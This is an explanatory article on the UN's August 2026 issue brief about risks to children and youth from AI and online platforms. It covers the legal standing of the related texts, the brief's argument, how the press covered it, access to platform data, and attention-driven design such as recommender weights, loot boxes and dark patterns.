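# The UN's August 2026 brief on children, youth and AI

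## The August 2026 brief and the terms it uses

On 10 August 2026 the United Nations Department of Global Communications published *Children, Youth and Information Integrity*, an issue brief on the risks that online platforms and artificial intelligence pose to young people. Its central warning, according to a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, *UN calls for stronger safeguards for children*, is that existing safety measures are not keeping pace with AI. UN News reports in *UN calls for urgent action to protect children from online information risks* that the department thinks time is running out to write children's rights into the rules for AI. Several of the brief's key terms have particular meanings inside the UN, and the texts behind the brief differ a good deal in legal weight.

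### The department and its briefs

The Department of Global Communications is the communications arm of the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The General Assembly founded it in 1946 as the Department of Public Information. Its original purpose, repeated in a United Nations (2013) draft resolution, was to promote "an informed understanding of the work and purposes of the United Nations". The department now works in more than 80 languages and has offices in 60 countries, by its own description on Devex's page *Department of Global Communications (DGC)*. It reports each year to the Assembly's Committee on Information, which oversees its work, according to a United Nations page on the department. The department can publish and try to persuade, but its mandate gives it no power over companies or governments, and it cannot fine, license or inspect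 anyone.

The information integrity team at the UN Department of Global Communications writes issue briefs, which are policy papers on a single topic, for policymakers and practitioners. Member states do not vote on them. The first, *From Principles to Practice* (2025), came out in September 2025 and set out the basic concepts and a three-step working method of research, risk assessment and response. The department wrote the second, *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026), with the Conscious Advertising Network, a UK-based group of more than 200 members. Published in April 2026, it argues that companies that buy advertising have leverage over how AI products are designed, because AI firms need the revenue. It has one short passage on children, which covers AI-generated sexual imagery of minors and algorithms that steer young users towards suicide-related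 content. The department published a separate brief on children in August.

### What information integrity means

In its first brief, the UN department defined information integrity as an information ecosystem in which reliable and accurate information is available to everyone, so that people can take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights. The term therefore covers both information and the conditions that let people find it. Under this definition, information integrity suffers if a town's only newspaper closes and nothing replaces it, even if nobody publishes anything false. *UN Highlights Urgent Need to Protect Information Integrity* (2026), from the broadcasters' union ABU, defines the term more narrowly, as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information.

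The department sorts the risks into three classes by what makes them possible. Technology-enabled risks include malicious use of AI and weak safety measures in product design. Access and distribution risks include the decline of independent journalism, unequal access to the internet, and algorithms that narrow what people see. Content-based risks include disinformation, hate speech and harassment. The August brief keeps the same three classes, as the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC, reported in *UN warns of growing risks facing children and youth in digital ecosystem*.

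Content moderation is much narrower than information integrity. It consists of a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote particular posts, and it mostly addresses the content-based class, usually after publication. People who work on information integrity tend to focus on underlying causes. At a session on climate disinformation that Digital Watch recorded in *Open Forum #19 Strengthening Information Integrity on Climate Change*, the panellists put less weight on individual pieces of misinformation than on media literacy, platform transparency and reform of advertising incentives. The distinction also matters politically, because a government that took information integrity to mean removing bad content would have an excuse for censorship. The department's definition expressly includes the protection of free expression.

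Information integrity also differs from AI safety in the technical sense, which is research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to find dangerous abilities before release. The two overlap when, for instance, a chatbot gives harmful advice to a teenager in distress. But a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, may be doing exactly what its developers built it to do when it keeps a 13-year-old scrolling until two in the morning. On the UN's account, the problem in that case is the purpose of the design.

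The framework behind the briefs is the Global Principles for Information Integrity, which Guterres launched in June 2024. They grew out of a United Nations policy brief of 2023 on digital platforms and a worldwide consultation that, as a United Nations page recounts, included youth-led organisations. The United Nations (2024) text has five principles:

- Societal trust and resilience: people have grounds for confidence in their sources, and societies can withstand attempts at manipulation.
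- Healthy incentives: technology companies earn money in ways that do not depend on tracking people and rewarding whatever holds their attention.
- Public empowerment: people control their own data and what they see online, and have the skills to judge it.
- Independent, free and pluralistic media: journalists can work safely and openly, and everyone can reach a range of reliable news.
- Transparency and research: companies disclose how information spreads and how they use personal data, and independent researchers can study that data without exposing anyone's privacy.

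The UN presented these as recommendations, with a separate set for each of seven groups, from technology companies and advertisers to states and the UN itself. The 2024 text already described children and youth as bearing "the brunt of risks to information spaces", and UNRIC's summary of the August 2026 brief opens with nearly the same words. The 2024 text also discussed generative AI. The August brief applies the 2024 framework to young people in more detail, including loot boxes in games and chatbots that influence how young people find information.

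### Children and youth

The brief's title names children and youth, two groups that only partly overlap. Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), a child is anyone under 18, unless the law of the child's country sets adulthood earlier. Youth is a statistical category that usually covers ages 15 to 24 in UN figures, but the range varies within the UN system. Two days after the brief appeared, the UN News article *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards* (2026) cited a report by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, that defines young people as those aged 15 to 29.

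Suppose a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old use the same chatbot. Both count as "young people" in the UN's figures, but the 16-year-old is also a child. A government that has joined the Convention must therefore treat the 16-year-old's best interests as a primary consideration when it writes rules for chatbots. It can ban companies from profiling the 16-year-old for advertising, require a parent's consent, or set a minimum age. The 22-year-old is an adult who, in most countries, can vote, sign contracts and agree to the use of personal data without anyone's permission. A law that kept a 22-year-old off a service for their own good would restrict an adult's freedom of expression and need a far stronger justification. The 22-year-old may be just as dependent on the chatbot, but any remedy has to come from rules that cover everyone, such as consumer protection, data protection or product safety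 law.

The same ambiguity affects the numbers. UNRIC and UN News both report near the top of their accounts that more than eight in ten people aged 15 to 24 are online (UNRIC says over 82 per cent). That age range covers three years of childhood and seven of adulthood, and it excludes younger children, such as nine-year-olds. Where the brief's claims concern children, evidence about "youth" is indirect at best, so it helps to check which group each figure describes.

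### Which texts bind anyone

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, or formally accept its duties. A non-binding instrument sets out commitments or advice but creates no legal duty, no matter how solemn its wording or how many governments approved it. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is the only treaty among the international texts in the brief's immediate background.

The General Assembly adopted the Convention in November 1989, and it entered into force in September 1990. By 1 July 2025 it had 196 states parties, according to UN DESA's *Investing in Young Children*. The United States has been the only UN member outside it since October 2015, when Somalia completed its ratification, as Human Rights Watch (2015) reported. The Convention therefore does not bind the United States, as Humanium's *Signatory States and Parties* notes. This matters for AI because OpenAI, Google, Meta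 and Anthropic are all American companies. Other governments can still regulate what those companies offer to children on their territory, but the US government has no duty under the Convention to do so.

The Convention is older than the public web and mentions neither the internet nor AI, but its articles are general enough to apply to both. Children's best interests must be a primary consideration in official decisions about them (Article 3), and children who can form their own views have a right to express them in all matters that affect them (Article 12). They also have rights to seek and receive information (Article 13) and to privacy (Article 16). Article 17 requires states to ensure that children have access to information from diverse sources and to encourage guidelines that protect them from harmful material. These two duties can conflict, and much of the current dispute over age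 limits is about how to meet both. All the Convention's duties fall on states, and a company acquires legal duties only when a state turns the Convention into domestic law.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, eighteen independent experts elected by the states parties, is responsible for applying this 1989 wording to current products. After a first report, states report to it every five years. It also publishes general comments, which interpret the treaty's requirements. *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* covers the digital environment, including artificial intelligence, and followed an international consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. In it, the committee wrote that states should require businesses to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments, which are structured examinations of how a product or policy affects each of children's rights. It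 also wrote that states should prohibit by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, and that content controls should block harmful material without restricting children's access to other information.

The general comment uses "should" throughout. Article 45 of the Convention allows the committee to make "suggestions and general recommendations", so a general comment carries weight because the committee wrote it, but it does not add duties to the treaty. A state that allows commercial profiling of children has ignored the committee's advice, but it has broken the Convention only if the treaty's own articles, such as those on privacy or exploitation, require a ban. Still, the committee asked for much of this in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so the idea of building children's rights into the rules for AI was not new in August 2026.

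The Global Digital Compact is a broader and weaker text, a set of commitments on digital technology outside the military domain. Member states adopted it without a vote on 22 September 2024 as part of the UN General Assembly's resolution *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* grounds their cooperation in existing international law, including human rights law. The children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, on its page *Global Digital Compact*, highlights the promises to strengthen legal protection of children's rights online and to give priority to national online child safety policies by 2030. Nobody can take a government to court for missing that date. But Guterres credits the Compact, together with the Pact, with giving the UN its mandate to convene governments on AI.

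The Global Principles have less standing than the Compact because member states never adopted them. They are the Secretariat's recommendations, and the August brief is a Secretariat department's advice on how to carry them out for children and youth.

### The order of events

Readers can easily run three events of summer 2026 together. UN News makes it easier still, because its story on the brief includes Guterres's line that no child should be "a guinea pig for unregulated AI". He said that in a speech five weeks earlier. The dates are these:

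- 6 July, Geneva: Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, and called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, three rules for any AI system a child can reach.
- 10 August: the Department of Global Communications published its brief.
- 12 August, New York: more than 600 young people met at UN headquarters on International Youth Day, and delegates presented a Youth-led Declaration on AI Policy and Governance.

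The Geneva speech, the brief and the declaration came from sources with different standing. The Secretary-General gave the speech, which is recorded in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He was addressing governments that had not come to negotiate a treaty, as the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin (2026) noted in *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up*. Their next meeting is due in New York in 2027. The brief came from one department of his staff. The declaration came from participants in a summit whose workshops the International Organization of Youth had run. The UN News headline described them as launching "new AI standards", which overstates what the declaration does. According to the article itself, the declaration will inform later UN work.

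Other meetings took place in the same months. On 7 July, during the Geneva dialogue, governments, UN agencies, technology companies and child welfare experts launched a coalition on children's rights and AI, which UN News covered in *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). On 22 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told a meeting in New York that children are often the last people anyone asks about AI, as UN News reported in *'Ask us first'* (2026). During the General Assembly's high-level week that month, Brazil, the Secretariat and two UN agencies hosted a discussion of how to put the Global Principles and the Compact into practice, according to UN News' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026).

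## What the brief argues and recommends

In the August brief, the UN Department of Global Communications mainly argues that the harm young people meet online comes from how companies design products and earn money, and that AI is making it worse. It asks states, technology companies, advertisers, news media and researchers to act. UN News, UNRIC, CADE and the regulatory news service MLex all describe the brief this way, but they differ in how strongly they state some of its claims.

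### Three classes of risk

The brief describes three classes of risk. One is technology-enabled risks, among which UN News mentions exploitation carried out with AI. For example, a student might make a sexual picture of a classmate with an image generator whose developer never blocked such requests.

The decline of independent journalism falls under access and distribution. In its April brief on advertising, the UN Department of Global Communications describes news outlets struggling to compete for readers and funding with polarising disinformation and misleading AI-generated content. Its first brief says that AI tools weaken the outlets further by taking and summarising journalists' work without permission or payment. A teenager who gets the news from such a summary may never visit the outlet that paid for the reporting.

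Content-based risks are the most familiar. An example would be a false story that a foreign government pays a 17-year-old climate campaigner. According to UNRIC, the department believes that all three classes of risk affect children and adolescents more, who are still learning to judge what they read.

A single incident can involve all three. Suppose that after a flood, a fabricated video of a collapsing dam reaches thousands of teenagers. Someone made it with an AI tool that had weak safeguards, a recommender system promoted it in their feeds, no local newsroom was left to check it, and the claim was false. Deleting the video addresses only the false claim. The UN Department of Global Communications likewise wrote in its first brief that different types of risk need different responses, from immediate action to long-term change.

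### How many young people are online

Most accounts of the brief open with two figures. Over 82 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet, and in low-income countries young people use it at almost double the rate of everyone else. Neither UN News nor UNRIC gives a source for these figures. The most likely source is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that publishes yearly estimates of internet use for this age group.

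The second figure is easy to misread because it gives the ratio of two rates but neither rate. For example, if 38 per cent of young people and 20 per cent of everyone else were online, the ratio would be nearly two to one, but most young people would still be offline. Some outlets also changed the comparison. Amelia, writing for Science Africa in Kenya, compared young people with "the general population", which includes young people. If they made up a fifth of the population in the example, this would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6.

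Both figures measure exposure. They show that a product's faults could reach a great many young people, but not how many are harmed.

### The argument in steps

The department's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm to young people online follows from product design and business models.
2. AI compounds that harm.
3. Present safeguards are not keeping pace.
4. Protection added later works worse than protection built in.
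5. Rules on AI should therefore include children's rights now.

UN News makes the strongest claim about design, that the harms are the product of business models that make money from attention and personal data, not an accident. The practices it lists include recommender systems that keep young users hooked, "dark patterns" (interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make), loot boxes (packs of random items that players buy in games), and advertising that hides its purpose. UNRIC adds behavioural advertising, which companies aim at a person based on recorded activity. CADE more cautiously reports only that the department links "some of these risks" to design and finance. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, takes the stronger view, calling harm to children the direct result of business practices and design choices, according to GMA Network's *UN says protecting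 children online an 'urgent priority'*.

The cautious version is hard to dispute, but the strong one needs evidence for two claims. The first is that companies chose a feature because it earns money, for which the best evidence is internal documents and accounts. The department's April figure that advertising supplied 75 per cent of Google's revenue in 2024 establishes only a motive. The second is that the feature harms children, which would ideally be tested by comparing similar groups who use a product with and without it. A survey that finds unhappy teenagers spending more time online can't settle this, because the unhappiness may be the cause. The strong version also doesn't fit everything on the department's own list. People who harass a young activist and governments that run disinformation campaigns have their own reasons, even if a platform's design may spread their work further.

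CADE lists three ways the department thinks AI adds to existing risks: synthetic content, recommender systems that outsiders can barely understand, and chatbots that increasingly influence how young people find information. To test this, researchers need to compare today's risks with those before AI. They can already do this for some harms, for instance by counting reports of AI-made abuse images, but will have to wait for others. In UNRIC's *Protecting children in the age of AI*, Livingstone, who researches children's lives online, says it is too early to know AI's full impact on children, and that damage to mental health might not show up for 10 or 20 years. She has seen no decline in young people's critical thinking in recent years. She also points to evidence that learning with AI helps children with some disabilities, but wants more research.

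Testing the claim that safeguards lag behind AI requires measuring both how fast children are adopting AI and how fast safeguards are developing. Le360's *UN calls for urgent action to protect children* (2026) cites an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that at least 20 million children in 10 countries had used AI by June, and that children were adopting it more than three times as fast as adults. More than two million of them had asked AI for advice about things that worried them. Progress on safeguards is harder to measure, because that would take a list of every law that already applies to AI products and a record of how often each is enforced. Counting only laws with "AI" in the title would make the gap look too wide, because data protection and consumer law also apply.

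The department had made a narrower version of this claim in April, when it wrote that few states had regulated AI in advertising specifically and that companies adopted voluntary standards unevenly. Child rights groups made the broad version in July, writing in a joint statement, CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, that companies' deployment of AI far outpaces the safeguards children need. Their statement shows wide agreement among people who work on the subject, but the groups were campaigning for new rules, and it does not replace the inventory.

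The brief's case for urgency depends on its fourth premise, which is also the one that most needs evidence of its own. According to MLex's *AI, social media firms should prioritize child safety in product design* (2026), the department wants AI rules to "incorporate children's rights from the outset, rather than retrofitting protections". Testing this would mean comparing the harm and cost in products or countries that built protection in early with those in others that added it later. The answer probably depends on what needs changing. A company can switch a default setting for all its users overnight, but taking a child's photographs out of a model trained on them is much harder, and so is giving up income that investors have come to expect. A good argument against early rules is that they rest on guesses about which harms will matter. A legislature that wrote detailed rules for children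 and AI in 2020 would probably have included little about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the value judgement that protecting children justifies some burden on companies and adult users. States that have joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child have partly made that judgement by accepting its rule on children's best interests. How much evidence they need depends on the measure. A government can reasonably require location sharing to be off by default for 13-year-olds without waiting for a 20-year study, because the rule imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. A ban on a whole type of product would need much better evidence.

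### A closing window, and how the press reported it

MLex reports that the department warned against a "wait-and-see" approach to AI regulation, and UN News reports that it said the window for writing children's rights into AI rules is closing. Neither phrase means that governance has already failed, and the department's advice about what to include at the "outset" would make little sense if it had.

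Headlines about the brief mostly used phrases such as "urgent action" and "stronger safeguards" rather than declaring failure. The closest to a verdict of failure is the headline of Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026), in which a global coalition says that AI companies fail children. Euronews published it on 6 July, five weeks before the brief, and the complaint was about companies. Merging the two stories produces a claim about governance that neither contains.

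The image of a closing window was not new either. *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (Euronews, 2026) had used it on 2 July. The forecast is hard to check unless someone says what would close the window. Governments might pass general AI laws without provisions on children and be slow to reopen them, or companies might come to depend on children's attention and data. CADE's summary points towards the second possibility, because it calls for addressing risks "before harmful practices become established".

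The brief received wide coverage, but much of it came from one UN News story. The Associated Press of Pakistan ran the story almost word for word. Amelia and Le360 followed it closely and added UNICEF's figures on children's use of AI. Similar articles in Pakistan, Kenya and Morocco are therefore not independent confirmation of what the story reported.

Some outlets also changed the meaning. Alsaidi (2026), in *UN urges action to protect children and youth from online risks*, reported for Syria's state news agency that the UN had warned of "excessive internet use". That phrase blames young people's habits and suggests self-control or stricter parenting as the remedy, whereas the department had blamed the product. In the United States, The Baptist Paper's *UN warning* (2026) took its headline from Guterres's July remark about guinea pigs and said the UN "found" serious and compounding threats.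 "Argued" would have been more accurate, since the department describes its briefs as drawing on existing research and expert insights.

### What each group would have to do

Most of the work falls to states, because only they can make the other recommendations compulsory. CADE reports that the department wants requirements for safety by design (building protection into a product before release instead of adding it after harm), stronger corporate accountability, and high privacy and safety settings by default. Legislatures would have to pass the laws, and regulators for data protection, consumer protection or online safety would enforce them. Evidence that the laws work would include a regulator with the power to inspect products, published child rights impact assessments, and decisions against named companies.

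The department also wants more investment in digital and media literacy, which would show up in education budgets. It wants young people to have a role in advisory bodies and in setting technical standards. Because a ministry can easily create a youth council and then ignore it, a published record of what the council advised and what the ministry did about it would be a better sign of compliance than the council's existence.

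According to MLex's summary of the brief, technology companies should put children's safety first in both product design and business models, and should not rely on age checks alone. Product design is easier to inspect than a business model. A journalist can register as a 13-year-old and check whether the account starts out private, whether strangers can send messages and whether one video leads automatically to the next. But a company could ship all the right defaults and still reward its managers for every extra minute that teenagers spend in the app, and only its internal targets would reveal this. UNICEF's *Industry Toolkit on Children’s Rights and Digital Marketing* guides platforms through policy commitments, impact assessment, monitoring and reporting, and complaint handling. Each step can produce a document for others to read, but the company writes these documents itself, so a regulator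 or an independent auditor would still have to check them.

UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (a different document from the department's first brief of the same name) records participants' concern that many AI tools run on shared household devices and serve both children and adults. Stronger limits for children may make these general-purpose tools less useful to adults. A chatbot that can't distinguish children from adults has to either apply the child's limits to everyone or guess who is using it.

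The August brief recommends that advertisers give priority to children's rights, relying on the leverage over AI companies that the department described in April. But advertisers often don't know what they are paying for, because their money passes through buying platforms, exchanges, selling platforms and verification firms before anyone sees an advertisement. The April brief therefore discusses "object-level transparency", a record that ties each payment to the exact post, feed or AI answer that carried the advertisement. With such records, a toy company could find out that its advertisement had appeared beside a chatbot's romantic role-play with a teenager, and an auditor could check whether the company then moved its budget.

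Advertisers have leverage over a platform only if they are prepared to leave it, and a platform with many small advertisers may be little affected by losing a few large brands. Some advertisers also profit from the practices that the department criticises. A games company that sells loot boxes is unlikely to lead a campaign against them, so for these firms the recommendation would need to be backed by law.

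According to UN News, news media should serve young audiences, and CADE adds a call for more investment in youth-focused journalism. Publishers and broadcasters would do the work, but many are short of money for the reasons the department itself gives, so the recommendation is unlikely to have much effect unless somebody else pays. Compliance is also harder to supervise here than anywhere else, because a regulator that judged whether a newspaper served the young properly would threaten the independence that the Global Principles are meant to protect. Outsiders can see whether an outlet employs reporters for younger audiences, how many young people it reaches, and who funds the work.

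The brief recommends that researchers close gaps in knowledge and include young people's views in their studies. Universities and their funders would have to act on this, and their published work would show whether they had. In practice, a lot depends on whether companies let researchers see the data.

### Access to platform data and the research gap

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform shows more material about self-harm to 14-year-olds than to 24-year-olds. She can set up test accounts with invented ages and record what they receive, but scripted accounts don't have a real person's friends, history or difficult periods. She can ask volunteers to share their feeds, but they may not be typical users. Only the platform has records of what it showed to everyone. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because there is no public feed and each conversation is private.

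In its first brief, the department said that researchers rely too heavily on whatever is convenient, including individual personalised feeds, because access to data varies so much between platforms. MediaWell, a project of the Social Science Research Council in the United States, reports that access to data is now shrinking while funders' priorities shift.

The August brief calls for "privacy-preserving" access for independent researchers, according to CADE. Usually, this means that someone vets the researcher and the question, the platform removes names and other identifying details, and the researcher works on a secure system and takes away only totals. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, argues that the UN has left the practical questions open. Neither the Global Principles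 nor the August recommendation, as CADE reports it, settles who may see which data, for what public purpose, under what safeguards and with whose oversight.

Chesterman proposes a model UN protocol, which UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, would develop with the Department of Global Communications and the UN human rights office. It would define the kinds of data vetted researchers could use, such as advertisement archives, the output of recommender systems, records of the origin of AI-made content and signs of coordinated fake accounts. An independent body would rule on any platform's refusal to provide data. The benchmark is three pilot schemes within five years, in elections, health and climate. None is specifically about children, and someone who is 13 today will turn 18 within those five years.

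Privacy protections can also hinder research on children. Chesterman notes that data protection rules restrict the profiling that manipulation depends on, but can also make manipulation harder to detect. In the self-harm example, the researcher needs to know which users are 14. A platform that stopped profiling children, as advised, might know less about their ages and interests and so have less data to give her. Broad age bands and totals would answer many questions without exposing anyone, but they would not help with rare harms, where a handful of cases might identify the children.

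Researchers know least about the Global South, a loose term for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The department observed in its first brief that most research on information risks focuses on English-language settings. In April it added that large technology companies consistently underinvest in content moderation in other languages, and it warned against letting companies use poorer markets to test AI systems they consider too risky to release elsewhere.

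This gap matters in low-income countries, where young people are nearly twice as likely as their elders to be online. Many of them may be using services that their parents and teachers have never tried, and findings from richer countries may not apply to them. For example, a safety setting tied to a personal account does little for siblings who share one phone.

Progress would be visible in where studies take place, which languages they use, and who leads and funds them. There is a precedent in climate research, where the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO co-chair, set up a fund and aims to extend research beyond the few countries that have had most of the investment. A similar fund for research on children would be a practical way to carry out the August recommendation.

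### Protection, participation and youth movements

In a statement that UN News published with the brief, Charlotte Scaddan, the UN's senior adviser on information integrity, said that protecting young people and giving them a voice "are not competing goals" and that "we have to do both."

Children have asked for both. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Children's rights and the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that the children consulted for the UN child rights committee's 2021 text on the digital environment wanted a much safer internet. They also wanted adults to stop treating access to it as an optional extra or a privilege to withdraw at will. Members of the coalition on children's rights and AI that formed in July committed themselves to including children's views in the design, release and oversight of AI systems. UN News (2026) reports that they regard this as a legal obligation under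 the child's right to be heard. But the two aims can still conflict, and Scaddan's claim is hardest to sustain for youth movements.

Young people organise online over climate change, human rights and corruption. UNRIC reports that their movements face disinformation campaigns, surveillance, coordinated attacks and censorship, and UN News adds that the organisers at risk are often young women, minorities and activists. The department's first brief describes such campaigns against researchers, journalists and civil society activists, in which attackers try to destroy the target's credibility and cut off funding, often through sexualised abuse. The intimidation has lasting deterrent effects.

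A 17-year-old might run an anonymous account that exposes bribery in her town council, and receive threats from strangers every day. To stop the threats, the platform could demand identity documents from all users or scan private messages. Either measure might help against the harassment, but a rule that removes her attackers' anonymity would also remove hers. The council's allies might obtain the records and learn who she is, and the scanning would cover her messages to her sources. Parental controls would not necessarily help either, if her father works for the council.

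The UN child rights committee recognised part of this problem in 2021. Fox Rothschild's *UN committee issues recommendations on the rights of children in digital environments* summarises the committee's position that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without their knowledge, and that whoever does it should always consider the least intrusive means available. The committee also wanted states to prevent people from routinely using anonymity to hide abuse. It did not say how to meet both aims when the state itself is the threat.

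The "least intrusive" test at least separates measures that serve both goals from measures that trade one for the other. A platform can limit how many strangers may message an account in an hour, keep location private by default, let a user block a whole group of attackers at once, and have trained staff review a coordinated attack quickly. These steps protect the 17-year-old without identifying her. Compulsory identity checks and scans of private messages offer some protection but make it harder for her to organise. Scaddan's statement holds for the first kind of measure, but the goals compete under the second kind, and a government has to show that milder measures would not have been enough.

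The choice of measure also depends on how much information governments have. Chesterman argues that when institutions lack the information to respond intelligently, they turn to blunt measures such as vague "fake news" laws, emergency takedowns and internet shutdowns. A shutdown would stop the threats against the 17-year-old while it lasted, and would also take her account offline.

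## Products designed to hold attention and sell advertising

The brief attributes harm to young people online to business models and product design. The way the products work makes it clear that companies earn money from such design. Researchers disagree much more about the harm to children, especially its size and which features cause it.

### How a feed chooses the next video

A recommender system on a video platform typically first picks hundreds of candidates from millions of videos, based on what the user and similar users have watched. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that this user will finish each video, like it, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each chance by a weight set by the company's engineers, adds up the results for each video and puts the video with the highest total at the top. It then uses what the user does next as data for the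 next round of recommendations.

Take two invented videos, one calm and one provocative, and a formula that counts only finishing and commenting. Finishing has a weight of 1.

| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40% | 1% | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.40 + 0.005 = 0.405 |
| Provocative | 35% | 8% | 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 | 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.39 |

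Only the weight given to a comment differs between the two cases, and the order of the videos flips once that weight falls below about 0.71. The ranking can favor the provocative video even if nobody at the company likes provocation or has seen either video.

The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook's ranking had for years counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material and were as active as before. People chose these weights and could change them, which is good evidence for the department's view that such outcomes are "not accidental".

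The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. This is harmless for a child who likes football, but it also means that a child who lingers on videos about sadness is shown more of them. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies of how the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. In the first, from 2023, Amnesty used accounts registered as 13-year-olds. After five to six hours, almost half the videos on accounts that had shown an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful. Such tests establish what the feed can show a child, but they don't measure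 how the videos affect a child's mood.

### How each practice earns money from a child

The department's second brief, published in April as part of the United Nations' *Strengthening Information Integrity* (2026) series, explained how platforms make money from attention. The longer people look at a screen, the more advertisements a platform can show them, so platforms collect data on users' interests, relationships and spending habits to keep them looking. Advertisers worldwide spent an estimated $1.14 trillion in 2025. By the department's figures, advertising supplied 98.6 per cent of Meta's $162.6 billion revenue that year. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a much higher revenue total of $201 billion.

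Small amounts of advertising revenue per child add up to large totals. Suppose advertisers pay $5 per thousand views and a design change keeps a teenager watching for another 20 minutes a day, long enough for ten advertisements. The platform earns an extra five cents a day from that teenager, or $500,000 a day across ten million teenagers. Companies don't publish their income from minors, but Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2023 that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion in advertising revenue from American users under 18 in 2022.

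Behavioural advertising raises the price of each view. A cosmetics brand will pay more to reach a 14-year-old who has just watched six videos about acne than to reach a teenager at random, because she is probably worried about her skin. The platform can target ads to her because it recorded what she watched. UNRIC reports that the department is concerned this model encourages practices that exploit children's psychological vulnerabilities.

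Hidden advertising works by keeping a child from noticing that someone is selling something. A toy company pays a popular creator to unbox its toys on camera, or pays a game's owner to let it build a branded world inside the game. The company then gains sales from children who might have been warier of an ordinary commercial.

Dark patterns earn money through choices that users didn't mean to make. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, of arranging its buttons so confusingly that players, many of them children, bought items with a single accidental press. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. Dark patterns can also earn money indirectly, as when a bright "accept" button and a faint "decline" one lead a child to hand over data for advertising.

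A player who buys a loot box pays for a chance at an item in the game. If a box costs $3 and has a 2 per cent chance of containing the costume a child wants, the child will need 50 boxes on average, or $150, and more than a third of children who buy 50 will still not have it. Many games sell boxes for an invented currency, which obscures the price. In January 2025 the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC charges over its loot boxes, and to stop selling them to under-16s without a parent's consent. Studies consistently find that people who spend more on loot boxes have more gambling problems, but the studies can't establish whether loot boxes cause the problems or attract people who already have them.

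Loot boxes make money without advertising, so a government ban on behavioural advertising to children would not affect this income and might push games companies towards loot boxes.

### Persuasive, manipulative and addictive design

All design steers people to some extent, so the objection has to be more specific. Persuasive design gives users a prompt or reason they would still accept if they understood how it worked. Manipulative design relies on users not understanding it, or on a weakness such as fear of letting a friend down. Addictive design is defined by its effect, which is that people who want to stop find it hard to do so. A feature can be manipulative without being addictive, such as a misleading "buy" button, or addictive even if it hides nothing from users.

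A daily-streak reminder can fall into any of these categories. A 12-year-old learning Spanish asks an app to remind her at six each evening, and the app counts the days in a row that she has practised. This is persuasion, and she may be grateful for it. If the app instead sends the reminder at 11.40 at night with a countdown, warns that her best friend will lose the streak too, and offers to restore a broken streak for a dollar, it is pressuring her with guilt and a deadline that the company invented. The streak is addictive, at least for her, if she has tried to give it up and keeps coming back in distress. A regulator could decide to ban the late-night message just by looking at the app, but would need data about users to show addiction.

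### What the research finds

Engagement ranking appears to keep people on a platform longer. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random group a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. A design can therefore change behaviour a good deal without measurably changing what people think.

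*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how social media affects wellbeing. The researchers recruited about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, and paid a random group to leave the platform for six weeks before the same election. The comparison group left for only one week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the Facebook leavers improved by 0.060 standard deviations and the Instagram leavers by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. However, the participants in both experiments were adults, and leaving a platform removes friends and news as well as the infinite scroll.

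Meta ran a smaller test of its own in 2020, called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed.

Other researchers doubt that the experiments show anything. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found a statistically insignificant average effect of 0.088 standard deviations. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has damaged a generation's mental health, reply that experiments with breaks of a few days mostly measure withdrawal, and that including them hides the benefit of longer breaks. Participants also know they are taking a break, and many can guess what the researchers expect them to feel.

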